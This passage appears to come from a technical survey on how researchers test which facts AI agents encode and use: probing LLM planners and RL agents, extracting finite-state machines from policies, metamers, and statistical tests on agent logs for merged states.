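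Li and colleagues tested versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Pythia, along with a small transformer trained from scratch. They trained two-layer probes for each fact on the activations from which the model predicts its next word. The recovery rate rescales a probe's score so that 0 means no better than guessing from how common each answer is, and 100 means perfect. These are the rates for Llama 2 13B, which solved 3% of the tasks when its prompt contained two worked examples and 88% after fine-tuning:

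| Fact | Abstractions that include it | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of the containers | none | 21 | 18 |
| Where every object is | dynamics | 4 | 8 |
| Where every object should go | dynamics | 11 | 11 |
| What the agent should hold at the end | dynamics | 7 | 6 |
| What the agent is holding | dynamics, Q* | 32 | 29 |
| Where the agent is | dynamics, Q* | 17 | 98 |
| Objects within reach | Q* | 44 | 91 |
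| Containers still to visit | Q* | 0 | 59 |
| Next object to handle | Q*, π* | 12 | 80 |
| Handle an object here, or move left or right | π* | 18 | 92 |

Fine-tuning greatly improved the recovery of most facts that serve the goal and hardly affected the others. The other fine-tuned models showed the same pattern. Strict scoring doesn't explain the low rate for object locations, because the probe for objects within reach also had to get the whole set right.

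The locations were still present elsewhere in the models' activations, however. When Li and colleagues probed the activations at the words that name an object, they recovered the object's location at a rate of 96. A transformer can attend to those words again at later steps. Probing at the point where the model chooses an action therefore shows which facts it has gathered there, and the model may still be able to use the rest later.

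Studies disagree on whether more varied training data leads a model to encode more of the world's state. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on plans that included random legal moves, the average recovery rate for the facts needed for the dynamics fell slightly, from 30.6 to 27.4. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on planning puzzles such as stacking blocks. Their models generally encoded the state better after training on random walks, which visit more of the possible states, than after training on optimal plans. The two studies used different tasks, training data and probed positions, any of which could explain the disagreement.

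Emami and colleagues also stopped each plan at a random step, appended each possible next action, valid or not, and probed the activations for whether the action was valid. Linear probes could separate valid from invalid actions even in some models whose output probabilities separated them poorly. A behavioural test based on those probabilities would have underestimated what these models encode.

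### Does reward teach the state?

Unlike the RePlace models, which learned by imitating correct plans, the agents Allchin studied learned from reward alone, in a game played on a hidden finite automaton. At each step the automaton receives a symbol, usually 0 or 1. In the main experiments, the agent chooses the symbol half the time, and the symbol is random otherwise. The agent sees every symbol, whether the choice is its own, and how many steps remain, but never the automaton's state. It earns a reward of 1 if the automaton finishes in an accepting state and 0 if not. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent wins if the final number is even.

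Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best achievable return exactly. Let V(q, r) be the chance of winning from state q with r steps left under the best play. V(q, 0) is 1 if q is an accepting state and 0 otherwise. For longer games,

V(q, r) = ½ × max V(q′, r − 1) + ½ × average V(q′, r − 1),

where q′ is the state that follows each possible symbol. In the parity task with one step left, the agent is sure to win if it chooses the last symbol and wins half the time if it doesn't. That gives ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 from either state, so 0.75 is also the best possible result for longer games. Random play wins half the time, or 67% of the best.

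Allchin takes three measurements. The first is the agent's reward as a share of the best achievable. The second is how far a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the true state exceeds that of always guessing the most common state. For the third, Allchin trains the same type of network directly on the true states to see whether it can represent them at all. A GRU, a network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, predicted the state perfectly even on sequences four times longer than those in training. So when a GRU agent fails to learn the state, the cause is how it was trained.

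The agents learned with PPO or with A2C, a simpler algorithm. Besides parity, this table covers a task in which the agent wins if the symbols form a binary number divisible by three:

| Training | Parity: reward | Parity: probe | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| A2C, five times as long | 0.67 | +0.02 | 0.95 | +0.34 |
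| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

Reward and probe score rose together here, and neither changed for A2C on parity. PPO also did worse on larger counters. Allchin compared PPO's probe scores with those of agents that received the true state as an extra training signal. PPO reached 99% of their score for divisibility by 3, between 52% and 61% for 5, 7 and 9, and 31% for 11.

Parity is an example of a permutation automaton, in which no symbol ever leads from two different states to the same one. A 1 swaps even and odd, and a 0 leaves them as they are, so an early symbol affects the state for the rest of the game. An automaton that records only the last symbol also has two states, but each new symbol wipes out the past. Allchin generated 153 random automata and trained five PPO agents on each:

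| Automata | State not recovered | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 103 permutation | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| 50 other | 20 | 13 | 17 |

"Not recovered" means an average recovery below 0.5. Moving this threshold anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, or using a non-linear probe, hardly affected how well permutation structure predicted failure. Some states might not have been worth telling apart, but merging those with the same value and the same best actions at every remaining horizon changed no automaton's classification. However, Allchin deliberately included many more permutation automata than a random sample would contain, and 40% of the other automata failed too.

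A likely reason is that the reward contains too little information about early actions. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, whatever the agent did before. If the agent's later choices don't depend on the symbols it sees, an early action affects the result only when the agent controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the chance of that is (½)¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Allchin proves a bound of this kind for permutation automata but presents it as a candidate explanation, because the bound may not hold for an agent that reacts to later symbols.

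Allchin says an agent has a perception gap when its network could represent the state but the trained agent doesn't recover it, and a planning gap when the state is decodable but the agent still plays badly. An agent for the checksum on product barcodes had a perception gap, falling short of the best return by 82% with a probe score of +0.03. An agent that had to make the sequence end in 1000 had a planning gap, with 41% of the best return and a probe score of +0.62. Rewards alone would show that both agents were failing, but not that the reasons were different.

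An agent with a planning gap may still use the state. On a similar task, Allchin edited the encoded state in five trained agents and checked whether the action changed as the automaton's rules predicted. The action changed as predicted in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits. Three of the five agents were above the random level, so they apparently used the state to some extent but still played badly.

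Agents rarely earned high reward without representing the state. Only 2 of the 106 automata with perception gaps had agents that reached 85% of the best return, and the median was 48%. This is evidence against the simple view that training on reward routinely produces agents that succeed through shortcuts. It is less reassuring about the lights-only car. Allchin excluded tasks in which random play does nearly as well as the best play, so ignoring the state usually lowered reward substantially. The lights-only car loses almost no reward by ignoring police officers if they stand at only one green light in a thousand.

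### Robots at aliased moments

A robot may need memory to tell apart states that look identical by the time it acts, a problem called aliasing. In *Chameleon* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm watches someone hide a ball under one of three cups and shuffle the cups, then has to pick the right one. In another task, it has to add several seasonings without skipping or repeating one, although the scene looks the same after each addition.

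Guo and colleagues trained linear probes to read the hidden fact at these moments. In the cup game, a probe on the current input was right 46.7% of the time and one on the robot's memory 83.3%, where guessing gives 33.3%. There were only 30 test moments, so the current input's score is 14 out of 30, which could easily be luck. In the seasoning task, with 270 test moments, the scores were 37.4% and 98.5%. Guo and colleagues give the chance level for this task as 3.7%, or 1 in 27, which is the chance of guessing three three-way choices in a row correctly. Compared with that figure, the current input looks quite informative. If each test moment involved only one three-way choice, however, guessing would give 33%, and the current input would reveal almost nothing.

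They also intervened on the memory in the seasoning task. The robot chose correctly 93% of the time with its memory intact and 40% when the relevant part was missing, while removing irrelevant parts had little effect. When they inserted the relevant memory from a different episode, the robot's choice matched the inserted memory 87% of the time. The robot therefore both encodes the distinction and uses it to choose. Across three tasks, it picked the right target in 80.8% of the manipulations it completed, compared with 20.4% for a version without memory.

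### Language-model agents

In language-model agents, the link between encoded state and action is weaker. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies GPT-OSS-20B as it navigates mazes drawn in text. Probes of the model's activations recovered a coarse map with the rough positions of the agent and its goal. After the model reasoned in writing, its activations contained less information about the maze's layout and more about the next move.

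Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, put the same model in a maze with a key, a locked door and a goal. They tested the probes only on states that were absent from the probes' training data:

| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
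| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one step | 95.5% | 60.8% |

The prompt states whether the agent has the key, so the perfect score for that fact doesn't require the model to have worked anything out.

Okcu and colleagues then measured how well the agent's moves fitted the state their probes decoded. They estimated from the agent's choices how much it valued each state, then calculated how much value each move gave up compared with the best move for the decoded state. The average loss fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the decoded state had become vaguer. This is only weak evidence that reasoning helps the model act on what it encodes, because the value estimates predicted just 29.2% of new moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions.

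Three of the failures they describe are more direct. The model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

Their interventions on the model's choice of move had uneven effects. Adding a sentence to the reasoning that recommended the model's second choice always switched its preference if it had been less than 70% sure of the move it eventually made, and did so in 62.5% of cases even when it had been at least 95% sure. Adding a direction to the activations produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random direction. Replacing all the activations for up to the last 12 tokens of reasoning worked in 20.8% of cases. These edits targeted the choice of move, not the encoded position or key, so they don't show whether the agent uses those facts.

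Mouseli and Moayedi's file task comes closer to office work. The agent has to archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Occasionally, it receives a message that a file's lock has been switched, and has to work out whether the file is now locked from the history, which stays in its prompt. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file violated a lock, compared with at most 2.3% with reasoning.

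When the model had to say whether a file was locked without reasoning first, it scored 0.99 at separating locked from unlocked files, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, as long as the lock hadn't changed since the prompt last gave its value. After an odd number of switches it scored 0.28, so it usually gave the outdated answer. The model grouped "locked, then switched" with "locked". Linear probes on the activations also got worse, falling from 0.83–0.97 to 0.47–0.69.

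However, this merge explains few of the violations. Of the 112 violations involving log files, 106 involved files that the prompt had described as locked and whose locks had not changed since. The model's answers about such files were almost always right. When Mouseli and Moayedi placed a correct table of all the locks directly before the command, the share of attempts that violated a lock fell from 49% to 32%. The share was 6% when the model wrote its own reasoning. Most of these failures therefore belong under "not used" or "outweighed".

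Activation patching suggests one reason the model's answers are a poor guide to its actions. Mouseli and Moayedi swapped activations between the histories in each of 53 pairs where both the answer and the action followed an outdated value. Swapping them at the earlier part of the prompt restored 81% of the difference in the action. The answer depended mostly on activations at the words of the question, where a swap restored 74% of the difference in the answer. Asking an agent about the state, or probing it at the question, can therefore test a different computation from the one that chooses the action.

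Much of the other recent work on probing agents looks at their decisions rather than their surroundings. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that a linear probe can detect whether a task needs a tool even when the agent fails to call one, and *Structured but Silent* (2026) lists several related studies. These state-probing experiments also use small models with public weights. Outside researchers can't probe the strongest commercial models because they can't access the activations.

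### Facts that nobody labelled

A tester has to choose a label before training a probe, and a slightly wrong choice can hide what the network encodes. Li and colleagues made a version of RePlace in which the agent also had to paint objects, always in a different colour from the one they had. When they probed a model fine-tuned on this version for the objects' colours, the recovery rate was only 2. A probe for whether a nearby object was *not* a given colour reached 38. The model had encoded the fact that determined which colours it could use, but a tester who had looked only for colours would have concluded that it did not encode colour information. Black-and-white labels similarly made the Othello board hard to find.

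Labels can also make a probe look better than it is. A probe for officers may be detecting their jackets instead, which the designers could check with images that show one without the other. But if they never thought of officers, they would have no label to train on, and every probe they did train could succeed even though the car treated the two green lights as the same state. Extracting a small automaton from the agent doesn't require such labels, because the method searches for whatever states are needed to explain the agent's behaviour.

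## Reducing an agent to the smallest state that reproduces its behaviour

Researchers can find out which situations an agent merges, without labelling the situations first, by replacing its internal state with the smallest one that leaves its behaviour unchanged. They can then look at which situations this smaller state groups together. If pictures of green lights with and without an officer are in the same group, they have found the lights-only car's fault.

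A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) notes that such a network is a finite automaton when it runs on a computer, because the computer's numbers have limited precision. But a memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible states, far too many to inspect.

### From a network to a finite machine

Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, introduced a method called quantized bottleneck insertion. It applies to recurrent policies that extract features from each observation, update their memory and choose an action from the memory. It works like this:

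1. Run the trained agent and record its features and memory at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders, one on the features and one on the memories. An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs it. Each unit in these bottlenecks can only be −1, 0 or 1, so every input gets a code from a finite list.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the agent, so that its features and memory pass through the codes at every step. If it now plays worse, fine-tune it to match the original agent's action probabilities.
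4. Run the new network and record each memory code, the observation code that followed, the next memory code and the action. These records form the table of a finite machine.
5. Minimise the machine by merging codes wherever this leaves its actions unchanged.

Suppose a network controls a sign at a three-space car park, which reads "spaces" or "full". The network may have different codes for the histories "in" and "in, out, in", though both leave one car inside. Minimisation merges these codes because the sign will read the same whatever cars arrive or leave next. It keeps one car separate from two, even though the sign reads "spaces" for both, because one more arrival fills the car park only if two cars are already inside. The smallest machine has four states, one for each number of cars from zero to three.

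Koul and colleagues first tried the method on tasks whose smallest machine they knew. They ran three tasks with different memory demands, using four combinations of bottleneck sizes for each, and recovered the smallest machine in 11 of the 12 cases. They also trained networks to accept or reject strings of 0s and 1s under seven rules. For five rules, they recovered the known machine with both bottleneck sizes they tried. One of the other two rules accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For this rule, the larger bottleneck gave the correct four states, and the smaller one gave 115. The last rule needs three states, and the method gave 11 or 12. Both of these rules are permutation automata, the kind Allchin's agents mostly failed to learn from reward.

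### Six Atari games

Koul and colleagues then extracted machines from agents for six Atari games, again with four combinations of bottleneck sizes. This table gives the best-scoring machine for each game, and the smallest one where several tied:

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Memory states, before → after minimising | Observation symbols, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373 → 3 | 372 → 10 |
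| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26 → 24 | 1 → 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 → 13 | 1,167 → 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 → 8 | 1,874 → 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,430 | 1,931 → 6 | 1,921 → 27 |

The Pong machine wins every point with three memory states, one for each action. Each observation symbol leads to the same state regardless of the current state, so the machine assigns an action to each of 10 groups of pictures and needs no memory.

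The Freeway and Bowling machines don't use input from the screen. In Freeway, the policy always moves up. In Bowling, it plays an opening sequence of moves and then repeats a loop, which Koul and colleagues say is hard to notice by watching the policy play.

The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders lost points because the autoencoders reconstructed some rare situations badly. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The original network pressed it, but the version with bottlenecks waited until time ran out.

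### What minimisation hid

*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) reports that the smallest machines were hard to interpret. In Ms. Pac-Man, one state covered both moments when a ghost was right beside the player and moments when no ghost was a threat. The same action may be right in both cases, so grouping them isn't necessarily a fault.

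Minimisation can also make a policy appear to rely on observations when it doesn't. Before minimisation, one Boxing machine had 1,274 states and played a fixed sequence of moves. It had no decision points, which are states where the next state depends on the observation. After minimisation, it had 19 states, all of them decision points.

For example, suppose a machine always plays "left, left, right", whatever it observes. Minimisation may merge the two "left" states because they have the same action. The merged state is sometimes followed by "left" and sometimes by "right", so the machine now needs the observation to determine which comes next.

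This may also affect the conclusion that the Pong policy needs no memory. With 373 memory states and 372 observation symbols, the full table has almost 140,000 cells. Most must be empty, because the game had no randomness and the agent kept meeting the same situations. If a symbol occurred in only one memory state, its effect in the others is unknown. The minimisation method is designed for tables with gaps, and a gap never prevents it from merging two states.

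Danesh and colleagues therefore started from the larger machines. They drew each run of states without a decision as a single arrow, which made the decision points visible. To test whether the decisions mattered, they removed one branch at a time at each decision point, starting with the least used, and sent the agent down the most used branch instead. They kept the change if the agent still scored about as well.

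In all seven Atari games studied, this removed every decision point without lowering the score, so the machines could play without input from the screen. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The result was the same for agents trained with R2D2, a stronger algorithm.

One Pong agent had a single decision point, at the start of each round. The ball starts in a slightly different place in odd and even rounds, and the agent used this difference to choose between sequences of moves, although one sequence was enough to win every round. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by checking whether the temperature is odd or even.

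As Danesh and colleagues acknowledge, it isn't surprising that fixed sequences can work in games without randomness. In such a game, the ball, the opponent's paddle and the time since the start always vary together, so we can't tell from the extracted machine which of them the network relied on. Freezing the opponent's paddle, as in the earlier test, at least separates the paddle from the ball.

The method had mixed results on tasks with randomness. For balancing a pole on a cart, it produced a machine with four states and two decision points that achieved a perfect score. It pushes left or right depending mainly on how fast the pole is tipping. For landing a spacecraft, one machine had 1,426 states and 195 decision points, and pruning removed only 11 of these. Minimising it to 41 states reduced the score from 180 to 165. In Atari games with added randomness, different episodes mostly passed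 through different states. Danesh and colleagues suggest that either the method is inadequate for these games or the networks have memorised many separate sequences.

### Choosing the size in advance

In one version of the method, described in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), each bottleneck unit can take three values, so B units allow 3ᴮ codes. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues identify the resulting growth in memory states as a weakness in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They instead train a second network with a fixed number of memory states to imitate the agent's actions.

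Hudák and colleagues found that a controller with three memory states came close to the original network's performance on seven tasks in which the agent sees only part of the state. On one task with 314,000 states, the network reached its goal with a probability of about 0.85 and the controller with 0.84. But the researchers chose the number three, so it isn't a measured minimum. The controller also reads the current observation, which had 158,000 possible values on that task.

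The small controllers did less well when one policy had to work in many variants of a task. In an obstacle-avoidance task with 7,056 variants, the performance gap between the original network and the controller widened as the network improved. A version of the imitating network with unrestricted memory performed about as well as the original, so the gap came from the limit on memory. An agent that handles varied conditions may therefore need distinctions that it would not need in any single condition.

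### Compact states for language-model agents

A language-model agent usually has no memory vector to compress, only a history in text. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Chittepu and colleagues replaced this history with a compact state. At each step, a program φ computes

new state = φ(old state, latest observation, last action),

and the model receives the new state and its task instructions, but not the history. The model was GPT-5.6 Luna. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments.

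They used a genetic search, which repeatedly modifies and combines the better candidates, to find a separate program for each of ten kinds of task. It began with a program that simply collected the history. In each round, a language model revised one program or combined two, guided by comments on where earlier runs had gone wrong. A candidate was acceptable if the agent kept at least 90% of its success rate with the full history and needed fewer tokens than with the starting program. The language model had up to three attempts to repair a candidate that failed. The search favoured programs with a high value of

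success rate − 0.0005 × tokens per step.

By this measure, saving 100 tokens counts as much as raising the success rate by five percentage points. The first new program was acceptable for only two of the ten kinds of task, so the later rounds were important.

These are the results on new tasks, with success rates averaged over three runs:

| Task | Success, full history | Success, compact state | Tokens per step, full → compact |
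|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | 99% | 96% | 281 → 82 |
| Examine an object in light | 98% | 100% | 296 → 247 |
| Clean and place | 70% | 73% | 519 → 245 |
| Heat and place | 78% | 85% | 555 → 172 |
| Cool and place | 75% | 73% | 561 → 167 |
| Place two objects | 92% | 89% | 430 → 402 |
| Lifespan | 86% | 92% | 260 → 136 |
| Forces | 64% | 69% | 394 → 412 |
| Classification | 44% | 46% | 395 → 169 |
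| Genetics | 69% | 86% | 401 → 247 |

Differences on single tasks are unreliable because each ScienceWorld task had only 12 to 16 test cases. On "Forces", the best program kept the last 40 steps, which was the entire history, yet the full-history agent's success ranged from 42% to 92% between runs. On the task of placing two objects, the search also found nothing better than recent history.

The state's content matters as well as its length. Across all the tasks, the success rate was 10 percentage points higher with the compact states than with recent history of about the same length. The reduction in tokens can also grow with the length of the task. In a navigation task of up to 576 steps, the full history reached 27,500 tokens, while the compact state stayed at about 250.

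Chittepu and colleagues then tested which parts of the state the agent needed. They hid one group of fields at a time from the model while the program continued to update the full state. They also counted how often the model's reasoning or actions mentioned each group:

| Hidden fields | Share of mentions in ALFWorld | Change in success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Progress on the task | 2.4% | −36.1 |
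| Recent observations | 10.5% | −29.3 |
| Places already searched | 20.4% | −29.1 |
| Objects and containers | 21.0% | −15.5 |
| Last action and its result | 2.8% | −10.0 |
| Objects held | 3.8% | −8.5 |
| Current location | 16.3% | −5.2 |
| Target | 22.8% | +0.5 |

The changes aren't strictly comparable, because each group appeared in only four to eight of the programs. Still, a model's written reasoning is a poor guide to which information the model needs. Hiding progress did the most damage, even though the reasoning mentioned it least often. The target was mentioned most often, but hiding it made no measurable difference because it was already named in the instructions.

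In the cleaning task, hiding the record of which objects were clean reduced the success rate from 73% to 4%. The agent picked up the right object and cleaned it over and over until it ran out of steps, because its state aliased "dirty" and "already clean".

### Why a sufficient state may not be the one the agent uses

Several different states can be sufficient to reproduce the same agent's behaviour. Danesh and colleagues reduced one Pong network to a machine with four memory states and 10 observation symbols, and also to a fixed sequence through 271 states that ignored the screen. Both scored 21. At most one of them can accurately describe how the network plays, and perhaps neither does.

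Chittepu and colleagues required the compact state to preserve only the agent's success, not its actions. An agent with the full history might search the cupboard first, while an agent with the compact state searches the drawer first, and both might find the plate. They proved that the loss in success can't exceed the difference between the two agents' action probabilities, added up over all steps. But two agents can act very differently and still succeed equally often.

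The hidden-field test shows what the model uses when it has only the compact state. With the full history, it might infer from an earlier message whether a plate is clean, or rely on some other clue that the program discards. So if a sufficient state omits a distinction, the agent doesn't need that distinction for those tasks, but it may still make it.

Giving a model both a compact state and the full history makes the problem worse. Gao, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Textual Belief States for World Models* that such a model can predict perfectly even if its written state is a constant with no information in it. They also compared two versions of Qwen3-32B in a text game. The first predicted from its written state alone, and the second could also read the history. On the more complex observations, the two predicted about equally well (0.71 and 0.69 out of 1), but the first version's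 state matched the true facts better (0.53 compared with 0.43). These models only predicted what would happen and did not choose actions.

### Different inputs with the same activations

A tester can also look for different inputs that a network represents in the same way, instead of shrinking the state. *MAME* defines metamers as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. A network is excessively invariant if it ignores differences that matter for the task.

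In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for ten image-recognition networks and two speech-recognition networks. They recorded a network's activations for a natural picture at one stage of processing. Then they adjusted the pixels of a random-noise image until it produced nearly the same activations. They also checked that the network put both images in the same category.

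People had to sort the metamers into 16 categories. They did little better than chance on metamers from the last stages, many of which looked like noise, although the networks recognised these images as well as the originals. Other networks also tended to have trouble with the metamers that people couldn't recognise, so part of the invariance was specific to the network that had produced them.

In these networks, each stage receives only the output of the one before. If two inputs produce exactly the same activations at one stage, no later stage can distinguish them, and neither can any probe of those activations, however large. An exact match would therefore be stronger evidence than a failed probe that a distinction is not encoded. Feather and colleagues' matches were very close but not exact.

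Their networks recognise pictures and words but do not act, and it is unclear whether anyone has used the method on an agent. A noise image that a driverless car represents as an empty junction would reveal little about how it represents real streets. A more useful test would keep an officer in the picture and adjust only the background until the activations matched those for an empty junction, but the tester would have to think of checking for officers in the first place. A recurrent agent's memory would have to match too, because it also affects the action.

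### Situations missing from the runs

Suppose the designers extract a machine from recordings of 1,000 green lights with no officer present. The lights-only car and a car that obeys officers act the same at every light, so their minimised machines could be identical.

A simplified copy can also behave differently from the original in new situations, making the agent look worse or better than it is. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets, then simplified the part that determines which earlier brackets the model attends to. On familiar bracket patterns, the copies made nearly the same predictions as the originals. On new patterns, the originals were still almost perfect, but the copies often differed from them. When brackets were nested more deeply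 than in training, another kind of simplified copy did slightly better than the original.

For the same reason, a proof about an extracted machine does not automatically apply to the network, and *Differentiable Exact Learning* requires further conditions before it does. Hudák and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the extracted controller, rather than the network, as the policy, though their guarantees still depend on an accurate model of the task.

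Testers can look beyond ordinary runs. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) uses an algorithm that chooses its own input sequences. It fills in a table with histories as rows and continuations as columns, and puts histories with identical rows in the same state. If the proposed machine and the network disagree on a sequence, the machine needs correcting. Hudák and colleagues search a list of task variants for the one where the controller does worst, then train the network further on it. Choosing variants at random left a much larger gap between the network and the controller.

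These searches can find rare combinations that ordinary runs would miss, but only among the inputs or variants that somebody has supplied.

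## Statistical tests on an agent's own records

Many agents leave a log of what they observed, what they did and what happened next. A tester who has only this log can't change the environment or read the agent's activations, but can still look for states that the agent has merged. If the agent merges two states that lead to different outcomes, events before it entered the merged state will often predict what happens afterwards, because they are a clue to which of the two states it is really in.

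Suppose a driverless car treats every green light where a lorry blocks the car's view as the same situation, and drives on. A safety driver brakes when necessary. The log contains 1,000 of these cases. In 500 of them, the car had detected a pedestrian walking towards the junction a few seconds earlier (history A), and in the other 500 it had not (history B). The safety driver braked 60 times after history A and 30 times after history B.

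The failure rates are 12% and 6%, and the overall rate is 9%. If the history made no difference, the standard error of the gap between the two rates would be

√(0.09 × 0.91 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 0.018.

The gap is 0.06, so z = 0.06 / 0.018 ≈ 3.3. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 1,100 logs, so the group should be split.

This comparison works because the car drove on every time. If it had slowed down more often after history A, the two failure rates would reflect different actions as well as different states, so the tester should also check whether the history predicts the car's action. Here the history predicts failures but not actions, so the car ignores a difference that matters. The log doesn't show whether the car failed to encode the pedestrian, forgot about them or gave them too little weight.

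A log also contains many histories to compare, and a tester who tries 100 irrelevant distinctions at the 5% level should expect about five false splits. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of distinctions tried. The pedestrian result would pass if it were one of 50, but not if it were one of 100. *Sequential Knockoffs for Variable Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a more refined method, which looks for the smallest sufficient set of state variables while limiting false selections. It also points out that someone who only wants to discard irrelevant variables should worry more about losing a variable that matters than about keeping one that doesn't.

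### Splitting a state when it changes the reward

*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (1991) introduced the term "perceptual aliasing" for representations that fail to distinguish different states of the world, and showed that it can destabilise reinforcement learning. In 1992, Chrisman proposed a remedy in which the agent learns a predictive model and splits its states when there is statistical evidence for doing so. Because the model is learned to predict observations, it may separate states whose differences don't matter for the task.

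In 1993, McCallum's *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory* changed the criterion so that the agent splits a state only when this helps it predict future reward. The agent therefore creates only as much memory as the task needs. In *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning*, McCallum wrote that both Chrisman's method and his own needed a very large number of training steps.

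His later algorithm, U-Tree, stores every experience and starts with a single state. It then tries possible distinctions, each based on one feature of the current observation or of an earlier step. For each, it compares the future rewards recorded on each side of the distinction using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks for any difference between two distributions, not just between their averages. If the test finds a difference, U-Tree makes the distinction permanent.

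*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (McCallum, 1996) tests U-Tree on a simulated motorway. The agent steers among faster and slower trucks but can look in only one direction at a time, so it has to remember what it saw elsewhere. The simulation has over 21,000 world states and over 2,500 possible sensor readings. Some situations require a memory of three steps, and keeping three full readings everywhere would give 2,500³ states, or more than 15 billion. U-Tree needed 143 states, and its policy drove better than one an expert had spent two hours writing by hand.

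### Choosing between two partitions

A split also has a cost, the larger estimation error that comes with more groups. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015), in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take this into account in an algorithm called ComparePair. It chooses between a coarse partition and a finer one. Each log entry has a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. The procedure is:

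1. Using the coarse groups, estimate the average rewards and transition probabilities from the log. Solve this model for its optimal action values, Q.
2. For each fine group and action, average r + γ max Q(s′, a′) over the matching log entries.
3. Find the largest gap between any of these averages and the coarse model's value for the same states and action.
4. Choose the fine partition if the gap is at least 2E, and the coarse one otherwise.

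The margin E allows for chance variation:

E = Rmax / (1 − γ) × √( ln(6GA/δ) / (2n) ).

Rmax is the largest possible reward, G is the number of fine groups, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of log entries for the rarest combination of fine group and action. δ is the accepted probability that the algorithm's guarantee fails.

In the lorry example, suppose driving on earns 1 if the safety driver doesn't brake and 0 if she does, and stopping always earns 0.9. Suppose the log also contains 500 stops after each history, and only the immediate reward counts (γ = 0). Driving on is worth 0.91 in the merged group, 0.88 after history A and 0.94 after history B, so the largest gap is 0.03. With δ = 0.05, 2E is about 0.16, so ComparePair keeps the merged group. It would need about 13,700 entries for each combination to choose the split.

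The z-test gave the opposite result because it tests only whether the two histories differ. ComparePair tests whether there is enough data for the finer partition to produce a better policy, and its margin has to hold for any rewards between 0 and Rmax. Keeping the merge makes the car drive on after history A when it should stop, but this loses only 0.02 per visit.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss from the chosen partition is at most the bound for the better of the two, multiplied by a factor proportional to 1/(1 − γ). This holds even if neither partition is perfect. But the proof assumes independent log entries that cover every action in every state, and a deployed agent's log rarely has that coverage. If the car never stopped at a green light, for example, the log has no data on the reward for stopping there.

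### Testing whether the present is enough

The methods so far require choosing a particular distinction to test. A more general test checks whether the recorded past helps to predict the future once the present is known. If it does, the recorded observations don't have the Markov property. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2020) trains two models on the log. The forward model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and the backward model predicts the previous observation and action from the current ones. If the current observation and action contain everything relevant, the errors of the two models should be unrelated, and their product should average out to zero.

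The test applies this idea to 100 random pairs of wave-shaped functions of the observations, so it can also detect relationships that a simple correlation would miss. It repeats the comparison over several time gaps and checks whether the largest average exceeds a simulated threshold. An imperfect model has a limited effect on the result, because the expected product is zero if either model is exact.

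Shi and colleagues used the test to decide how much history to include in a state. Their data covered six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks, with hourly records of blood glucose, meals, exercise and insulin. With one, two, three and four hours of history, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. They stopped at four hours because that p-value was the first above their threshold of 0.01. Of the ten lengths they tried, four hours also produced the policy with the best estimated value, at −52.6, compared with −90.8 for one hour and −54.9 for eight. With six patients, the small difference between four and eight hours is weak evidence that four is the best length.

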